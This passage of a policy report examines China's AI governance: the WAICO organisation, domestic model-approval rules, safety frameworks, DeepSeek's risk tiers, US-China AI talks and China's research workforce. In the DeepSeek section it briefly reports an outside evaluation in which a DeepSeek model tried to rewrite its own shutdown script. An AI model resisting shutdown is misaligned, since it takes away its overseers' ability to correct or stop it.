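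His other example is a WAICO with three members, the minimum needed to establish it. Two members would be a quorum, and he says that one of them could then pass a decision. But a two-thirds majority of two members requires both votes. One vote would be enough only if the other member abstained, and a member willing to abstain would probably have let the decision pass by consensus anyway.

China has no veto under these rules. In a three-member WAICO, the other two members could outvote it. With 38 members all voting, China would need 12 allies to block a decision. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters, having designed the organisation, and supplying much of the technology and training that other members want.

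### Who has joined

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Six more signed on 31 July, among them Vietnam and Iran, as reported in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists the first 37 signatories in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*:

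| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC counts Russia here) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
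| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the official count had reached 38. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China accounts for much of that population and Russia for much of that territory.

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and every EU country are absent from the list of 37. So is India, although it belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies in which China has pushed similar ideas. Thailand is also absent, although its prime minister spoke at the opening of the conference. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many governments attended without signing, at least at first.

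A country does not become a full member just by signing the agreement. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to do so, and no other ratification had been reported by early December. The agreement needs two more ratifications to enter into force. It will probably get them, since 37 other countries have signed, but an organisation with three or four members would have a weak claim to represent the Global South.

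### The dispute over China's motives

Critics see WAICO as part of an effort to spread the way China governs technology at home. In *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Arindrajit Basu argues that Beijing used to rely on exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and now also tries to change the institutions and norms (shared expectations about what governments may do) that govern such technology. In his view, China wants norms that entrench state control instead of protecting individual liberty. He expects it to use WAICO to settle positions among friendly governments and then take them to the UN. China and Zambia already co-chair a similar group there, which includes about 80 countries and UN bodies.

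Some of this already appears in the wording of joint documents. In Shanghai, Xi called for coordination of "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards", and Article 3 of the WAICO agreement gives the organisation nearly the same task. An AI declaration by the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a bloc led by China and Russia, uses much the same phrase, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Governments that sign such documents have accepted China's vocabulary, but it is harder to tell whether they have changed any law because of it.

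Basu doubts that China is persuading developing countries. He found that they had not endorsed its AI vision as a whole or backed its proposed institutions, even though many used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars. They want help from China, the EU and the United States, and many see value in human-rights safeguards. He wrote this in May 2026, two months before the signing in Shanghai, so his point about institutions is out of date. His broader point still holds, because joining a body that offers training and technology does not commit a country to Chinese rules on speech, and a government may sign mainly to keep its options open.

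Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, are more worried about American companies. Both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute. They think Chinese rules could spread through international standards bodies and regional agreements, and above all alongside Chinese equipment. In 2025 China filed 505 proposals with the two main international bodies for industrial and electrical standards, many of them about AI and the internet. Since 2017, Chinese companies have invested in or contracted for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries. A ministry that has bought Chinese equipment and taken advice from Chinese consultants might copy Chinese rules because that is convenient.

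Under one Chinese standard, a developer checks 4,000 items from each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5% are "illegal and negative". If other countries adopted such tests, Chinese models would already comply. An American company would have to build a special version, accept censorship, or leave the market. Google faced a similar choice in China and withdrew its search engine in 2010.

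This mechanism is plausible, and Wong and Fedasiuk cite joint AI standards that China has announced with Laos and Cambodia. But they name no country that has copied China's training-data rules, so the harm to American companies is still a forecast. Their claim that the Action Plan's laboratories and datasets could exclude American competitors "by design" goes beyond the plan's text, which invites leading AI countries in general to take part. They acknowledge that Chinese engagement may have been more for show than substance, and they want the United States to join the talks and compete there.

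The best evidence that Chinese norms can spread abroad without a treaty comes from Chinese AI models. Wang cites a study by the China Media Project, a research group, of a Ugandan chatbot built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Blablová likewise expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. She thinks that, for now, WAICO mostly groups together projects that China was already running with individual countries. She adds that it could make AI safer if it led to stricter testing of Chinese models, some of which are easier to trick into unsafe answers than their Western rivals.

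Defenders of WAICO answer that existing arrangements leave most of the world out. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026; roughly, "In global AI governance, action is what counts"), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily, describes governance as fragmented and developing countries as badly under-represented. The Chinese scholar Liang Zheng writes in a Xinhua column, *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (Liang, 2025), that the Action Plan reflects a broad international consensus. This claim is hard to test because the plan came out of a conference in Shanghai and has no list of signatories.

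At the signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading international institution. The RCC, the communications body of the post-Soviet states, said in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that it hoped for "balanced rules of the game" that took account of countries still building their digital capacity. Six of its members were among WAICO's 29 founders. Guests at a ceremony held by China can be expected to praise it, and Guterres endorsed wider participation but no particular Chinese rule. But the complaint about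 representation has substance, because most developing countries do not belong to the OECD, whose AI principles preceded all of China's proposals.

Both sides' accounts can be true. China can offer poorer countries a real say in AI governance because it expects them to support it against export controls and buy from its companies. The agreement settles little about which rules WAICO will promote, since it leaves them to a Council that does not yet exist. The Council's first decisions on technical standards will be better evidence of China's aims than the speeches, particularly if members choose between Chinese standards and those of the international bodies that the Action Plan endorses.

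## Would China accept limits on its own most advanced AI?

Chinese AI companies already follow domestic rules that American companies do not face. Most of these rules govern what an AI service may tell the Chinese public. They do not cap how capable a model may become, and the main one exempts models that a company does not release. Chinese leaders often say that AI must stay under human control, but China has not yet accepted any domestic or international rule that would make a Chinese laboratory delay or stop training a model.

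### The rules at home

Chinese regulators usually write narrow rules for particular technologies, a method that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls "small-incision" legislation. Three such rules and one change to a general law matter most for advanced models:

| Rule | In force since | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Companies must file details of the algorithms that choose what users see |
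| Provisions on "deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Extends filing to software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Sets rules on content, training data and security assessments for services open to the public |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Commits the state to supporting AI and monitoring its risks; raises fines for security failures |

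Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, AGORA translation) requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property and privacy. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compares China's rules with California's AI law. California requires companies to plan for an AI system that escapes human control or causes many deaths, while China's rules concentrate on controlling information and protecting data.

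China's amendment to its Cybersecurity Law added AI to that law for the first time. The new Article 20 directs the state to support research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to strengthen "risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision", as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. It gives developers no new duty. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). That maximum applies to disasters such as a major loss of function in critical infrastructure, so a company would not incur it merely by building a dangerous model.

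Chinese officials do enforce the AI rules they have. In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration penalised the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for failing to label AI content properly (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

### How a company gets a model approved

The Interim Measures require a security assessment and a filing from any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots. The text doesn't explain how this works. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, pieced the procedure together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes roughly these steps:

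1. The company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. This is largely a formality.
2. If the product is open to the public, the company makes a second and much harder filing for the model itself. It hands over a security self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial cyberspace authority test accounts, so that officials or their contractors can try the model before launch.
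4. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.
5. After launch, the company and the regulator stay in contact.

According to Jernite and colleagues, the company also has to disclose the model's size and architecture, where its training data came from, and how much of that data is Chinese. The lawyers told Bit Wise that the procedure was informal and kept changing, so the details may have changed since 2024.

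Scholars disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie argued that regulators had turned the filing into something closer to a licence, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view. A company can't formally fail, but it can be held up for a long time, and it can't launch while it waits.

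Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* shows the number of accepted filings rising from 190 in August 2024 to 302 at the end of that year. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) puts the number at 346 by the end of March 2025. DeepSeek is on the list. The government doesn't publish the filings it has held up, so outsiders can't calculate the pass rate.

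The Chinese state can therefore stop a powerful company from launching a model, and it examines models before the public sees them. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that China could therefore easily enforce rules on catastrophic risks, since its content rules are already far more onerous than anything in American or European law on such risks. The argument is good on whether China has the legal power, but weaker on whether it has the skill, because checking whether a chatbot gives approved answers about politics is a different job from checking whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The argument also doesn't show whether Chinese leaders want such rules.

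### Do the rules reach training and internal use?

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. An earlier draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, but regulators narrowed the scope by dropping "develops" from the final version, according to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

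For models released to the public, the rules also cover training. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful data in pre-training and later training, and Article 19 lets officials require them to explain where the data came from and how workers labelled it. A draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA), set requirements for training data sources and content, data labelling and model security during development, before a service goes online. The final standard applies to service providers, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

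How far the rules reach thus depends on what a company does with a model:

| Use of the model | Do the Interim Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot for the Chinese public | Yes, including its training data |
| Product sold only to businesses in China | Often not, though officials sometimes interpret "public" broadly |
| Service offered only abroad | No |
| Research or other use inside the company | No |

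The exemption for internal use matters more now that AI helps build its successors, because a laboratory's best model may do important work long before anyone files it for approval. During that time, the model could escape its developers' control or a thief could copy it. The Interim Measures alone would give a Chinese regulator no right to be told that the model existed.

Courts could deal with some of the harm after it happens. An opinion of the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable only if they are at fault, and the official commentary calls for more care from developers as their systems become more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

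China may soon close part of the gap. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on an AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) (the news site Phoenix; roughly, "China fits AI with a safety valve") reports that developers would have to strengthen risk management and disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To lighten the burden, Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can experiment under supervision. The effect on frontier models depends heavily on whether "life cycle" includes models that companies never release.

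China might not need a new law. Compliance Week suggests regulators could add requirements for frontier models to the existing filing, such as disclosing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously, and reporting changes after retraining. Chinese regulators tend to extend instruments they already have. But the expanded filing would still not cover models used only internally unless regulators also dropped the condition that a service be open to the public.

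### Safety frameworks and the safety association

China's official guidance goes further than its binding rules. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, grades systems by how intelligent they are and how widely people use them. It lists loss of control as a risk and recommends "circuit breakers" that humans can operate. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and advises developers to keep sensitive material about them out of training data. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model involves dangerous knowledge. According to Mills, a third version followed in September 2026 and covers AI agents and open-source models.

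The framework is voluntary, but technical committees are writing standards for some of these concerns, which regulators can later make compulsory. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a standards report on agents mostly deals with data leaks and misuse of tools, but also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations (false answers presented as fact) as examples of the risks the benchmark addresses.

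The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit, is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, describes it as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, computer scientist Andrew Yao and State Council adviser Xue Lan.

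As of June 2025, CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models, and it could not impose requirements on Chinese developers. Some of its members do run tests, including for dangerous chemical knowledge, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear. They think several of the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

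### DeepSeek's policy and open weights

Chinese companies have made some safety commitments. Zhipu AI, a large Chinese developer, joined the corporate pledges at the Seoul summit in 2024, though the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement there. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, have published a framework for managing frontier risks, which includes "red lines" that a model should not cross.

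The most specific company commitment came on 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model in the world and the strongest model that companies offer only as a service (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, roughly "DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; its strongest models face stricter review before open release").

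| Tier | The new model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The usual safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and evidence of a wide enough margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

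Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an outside test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Those rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

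One weakness of the tiers is that they measure a model against its rivals, so the standard loosens as the rivals improve. If another company publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that was in L2 can drop into L1 without becoming any safer. This makes some sense, since withholding a model achieves little when people can download an equally dangerous one. But if every developer reasoned the same way, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The committee's members also come from within DeepSeek, which invites outside experts only when it thinks it needs them. Liu doubts that companies will strictly keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

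DeepSeek's policy is unusual in China, where developers normally publish their models' weights. Jernite and colleagues counted twelve Chinese organisations that had trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters by September 2026, and all twelve had published the weights of at least one. Only two of the six American developers at that size had done so. Wang Ruomeng said that the government would continue to encourage the publication of weights.

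China's willingness to let developers publish their models' weights is limited evidence that it lacks a strong wish to control frontier AI. A government that expected to impose tight limits later would have reason to keep the weights at home, but officials may have judged that the models published so far were safe enough. Keeping weights secret doesn't prove caution either, since American companies do so partly to charge for access. China examines a chatbot's political answers before its own citizens can use it, yet lets the developer publish the underlying model worldwide, where users can remove its restrictions.

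China's government is becoming more selective about what technology leaves the country. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies that distinguish the transfer of technology from access to some digital services, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Such controls would affect who gets Chinese AI but would not make it less capable.

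### Talks with the United States, 2024 to 2026

China and the United States have held official talks on AI since 2024. Their agreements so far are short and are recorded mostly in separate accounts by each side.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks on AI | Both governments confirmed the talks; no joint text |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries of the meeting |
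| Beijing, May 2026 | A new AI dialogue | The two sides held its first session in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Continued dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments announced them |
| Washington, September 2026 | Joint prevention of misuse | China's summary |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | The US Treasury Secretary's account |

Six months after the Geneva talks, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest limit on AI that China has accepted in talks with the United States, but both governments gave up little, because neither was known to want AI to make that decision. The two leaders set up no way to verify that either country complies.

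Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue, meaning the first of the new series. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

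Xi and Trump then met at the White House on 24 September and gave quite different impressions of what China wanted. Hours beforehand, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. At the welcoming ceremony, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries. China's summary of the meeting went further, quoting Xi as saying that the two sides could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and Trump as wanting more cooperation. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had not published its own summary by the next morning.

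The firmest results were procedural. 凤凰网 quotes the Chinese text of an eight-point consensus, under which the two countries would set up an AI dialogue, meet again in November and open a channel for AI incidents. Axios reported that the United States had also announced the dialogue and the channel. Both governments are on record, so either could embarrass the other by abandoning the dialogue and the channel.

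The military agreement in Shenzhen is less firmly established. Bessent described it on television on 20 November, the day after the two presidents met, and gave it two different scopes. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and then that no major military operation should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Only the first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. According to China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", which is compatible with either version. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

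China and the United States have enough shared concerns about AI to hold more detailed talks. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, coded 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, in their original languages, for the risks they raised and the remedies they proposed. They found at least moderate overlap on every major type of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on some, such as users knowing too little about how AI systems work. They finished coding in June 2024, and one of their main American documents was an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. They also graded the overlap through discussion, without formally testing whether different coders would agree. The study identifies subjects on which officials would understand each other, but it can't show that either government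 would make concessions.

### How much do Chinese statements reveal?

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a short memo, collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists that suggest China might accept limits on its most advanced AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

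Several of the most senior Chinese officials have made consistent statements like these over three years. Trump, by contrast, called fears about AI a hoax in September 2026. China's concern about AI also appears in the safety framework and technical standards, which officials wrote largely for Chinese companies. Those documents are better evidence than speeches abroad, because diplomats have less to gain from them.

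However, MIRI chose the memo's entries to support a position it advocates, and it left out contrary evidence. Five of the 12 entries concern scientists, policy experts and CnAISDA, who do not speak for the government. One of them, the AI researcher Yi Zeng, signed a public call to pause large AI experiments, but no Chinese leader has endorsed it. MIRI also presents China's 2025 Action Plan as renewing the country's earlier call for global governance, without mentioning that the plan dropped the request for an international institution to govern AI.

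Sceptics can accept all of these quotations and still doubt that China would agree to limits. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese leaders have voiced concern about safety while giving priority to innovation and economic growth. Roytburg reports that while Xi was talking about control in Washington, looser American restrictions on chips were among his main requests. More chips would let Chinese laboratories train more capable models sooner. The request doesn't refute the hopeful reading, because a government might want this and also want a limit that bound both countries, but China wasn't asking for such a limit.

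China's answer would depend largely on which limit the other side proposes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries begin with something all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. China would lose almost nothing by agreeing. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities would be a greater burden, but it would suit a state that already tests them for content. A cap on the capability of new models would set American and Chinese interests against each other. If it were set at the current American level, China could keep catching up until it reached the cap. A freeze that left each country where it stood would preserve the American lead, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse that kind of deal. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the same meeting that safety measures must not become a way of denying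 technology to others. China makes the same complaint about export controls, so it would probably check whether any proposed cap had that purpose.

### What would count as evidence

A binding text would be stronger evidence than another speech that China would accept limits on its most advanced AI, particularly if its duties depended on what a model can do and not on whether the public can use it. The planned AI law is the first opportunity to adopt one. China's existing Interim Measures are an example of serious rules, because they specify duties, the agencies in charge and the power to suspend a service. If content rules stay compulsory but the new law covers dangerous capabilities only through voluntary guidance, that would suggest China is less willing to restrict capabilities than content.

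Accepting inspection would be stronger evidence, because a government that lets others check its conduct can no longer cheat in secret. Chinese officials can already inspect the providers of public AI services. Extending these inspections to companies' internal models would be a domestic step, and admitting foreign inspectors would be a much larger one. The incident channel offers an earlier and less demanding test. If China used it to report a failure at one of its leading companies before foreign researchers discovered it, Chinese leaders would have accepted some embarrassment for the sake of safety.

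The best evidence would be China keeping to a limit that put it at a disadvantage. American companies have begun to accept such limits. Liu reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the training of its next model from November to January. DeepSeek's policy, as Liu describes it, covers the release of models and not their training, so the company could follow it fully without slowing development. The policy will first be seriously tested when DeepSeek has a top-tier model. Even then, a decision to withhold the weights would be hard to interpret, because a company with a frontier model can also make more money by keeping it closed. A published test result that explained the decision would help distinguish safety from profit as the motive, as would a regulator's refusal to approve a model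 because of its capabilities rather than the content of its output.

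## Does China have the researchers?

China has enough AI researchers to build models close to the frontier, and it trains most of them at home. But researcher counts are a poor measure of who can run the largest training jobs, and many of the researchers who keep American AI ahead also grew up in China.

### Counting researchers

China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to data from the company Digital Science cited in The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*. Students make up 47% of China's researchers and about 30% of the West's, The Economist reports. China can therefore expect many more trained researchers soon, but its lead among experienced ones is smaller, if it has one.

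China also publishes the most papers on AI. Jin and colleagues find that its output has risen sharply relative to America's, even when they give more weight to highly cited papers. Paper counts measure only quantity. Citations are a better sign of influence, but they take time to accumulate, and neither measure covers work that companies keep secret.

Studies of elite AI researchers mostly use papers from NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference, which accepted about a quarter of the more than 21,000 papers submitted in 2025. The Economist took a random sample of 600 of that year's papers and traced where their almost 4,000 authors had studied and where they worked. It followed the method that MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank, had applied to the 2019 and 2022 conferences. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang,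 2025) reports the earlier results.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from a Chinese university | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | About 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | About 32% |

The number of authors who studied in China has grown, and a larger share of them have stayed. Roughly a third of authors with a Chinese first degree had remained in China in 2019, compared with 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Nine of the ten universities that produced the most authors in 2025 were Chinese.

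The Economist points out that the conference may not represent the field. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that publish little, and so may not appear in these figures. American secrecy may therefore partly explain why China overtook the United States between 2022 and 2025.

Doctorates are a more direct measure of research training, but the best figures on AI doctorates cover where graduates settle, not how many each country produces. Enrolment is the only guide to the supply of future graduates, and it is a rough one. About two-fifths of Chinese university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, around double the American share, but most of them will never work on a frontier model.

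### Who built DeepSeek's models

The people behind a leading model are a much smaller group. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University, traces the backgrounds of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, they found profiles for 211 and past employers or universities for 201. In June 2026 they published an update through the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, which added two more DeepSeek papers.

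| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations had never studied or worked outside China, as far as the catalogue shows. Of the 49 people in the first study with an American affiliation, 31 had it for only one year, nine for two to four years, and nine for five years or longer. Only three of those last nine were still at American institutions.

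Zegart and Johnston also dispute the story that DeepSeek succeeded with novices. The 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the 265 authors listed for OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's core team with OpenAI's full list, and DeepSeek's full list had a lower median than OpenAI's and a far lower average. The DeepSeek researchers' citation counts have jumped since then, partly because DeepSeek's success led others to cite its 2025 papers heavily.

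The data have other weaknesses. Author lists include people who are not researchers. Of the 197 people on the V3 paper, 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data and 17 handled business and compliance. OpenAlex seems to have confused some authors with namesakes. It lists a past post at Pharmaron, a drug-research company, for Dejian Yang, a core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model, and the American affiliations include a children's hospital and a maker of fuel cells. These mix-ups make careers look more international than they were, so the true share of authors who never left China may be higher. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors held a foreign degree. Both findings could be right, since a person can spend a year at a foreign university without taking a degree there.

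### Who stays in the United States

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then fails to keep them. In the update, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But the sample includes only people who had written papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and most people who work for a Chinese company live in China. Researchers who studied in America and stayed there would rarely appear on those papers. The study is therefore poor evidence of how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, though it is good evidence of how DeepSeek's team came together.

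Measuring how many researchers from China leave the United States requires starting with people who are there and following them over time. Sheehan and Zhuang did this using the 2019 NeurIPS sample of 675 researchers. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

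With only 100 people in the sample, the share for the whole group could plausibly lie anywhere between about 79% and 92%. Even the low end would be a high rate for years that included a pandemic and repeated disputes over visas. It is also close to the older pattern. Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years, according to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*

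The ten who went to China are important despite their small number. Two of them founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned in 2023 to start Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Returning seems to have become more common since then. The Economist found that in 2019, 12% of the Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had gone back to China; by 2025, 28% had. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's 87%, because their 100 people were already established in America in 2019, whereas the 28% figure covers a group that includes recent graduates and people who studied in countries other than America. That group also leaves out anyone who has joined an American laboratory and stopped publishing, which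 would make returning look more common than it is.

### Why they leave, and what visas have to do with it

From 2018, the US government imposed or proposed restrictions on student visas, and officials discussed banning Chinese students altogether. Applicants waited a long time for renewals and could not be sure of finishing their degrees. Prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in prominent cases, many of which collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. More recently, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

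China also became more attractive to AI researchers over the same period. Ten years ago few places in China offered work on the most advanced AI, and now several do. Early-career researchers who had moved back told The Economist that the job market, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the drawbacks. Some still thought America had the better research environment, and some complained of fierce competition and long hours at Chinese companies.

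These changes happened at the same time as each other and as the pandemic border closures, so the figures cannot show how much of the shift American visa policy caused. The policy has probably had more effect on whether Chinese researchers move to the United States than on whether they stay. Most of those already there remained through years of hostility, while a growing share of Chinese graduates never went.

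Supporters of tighter rules see academic exchange with China as a security risk, because students may take what they learn to a rival. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that restrictions weaken American research more than they harm China. The Hoover Institution, in its summary of the DeepSeek study, warns that visa limits could speed up China's training of its own researchers. That would require Chinese universities to offer good training to the students who would have left, and the NeurIPS figures suggest that many can.

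### Recruitment and travel limits

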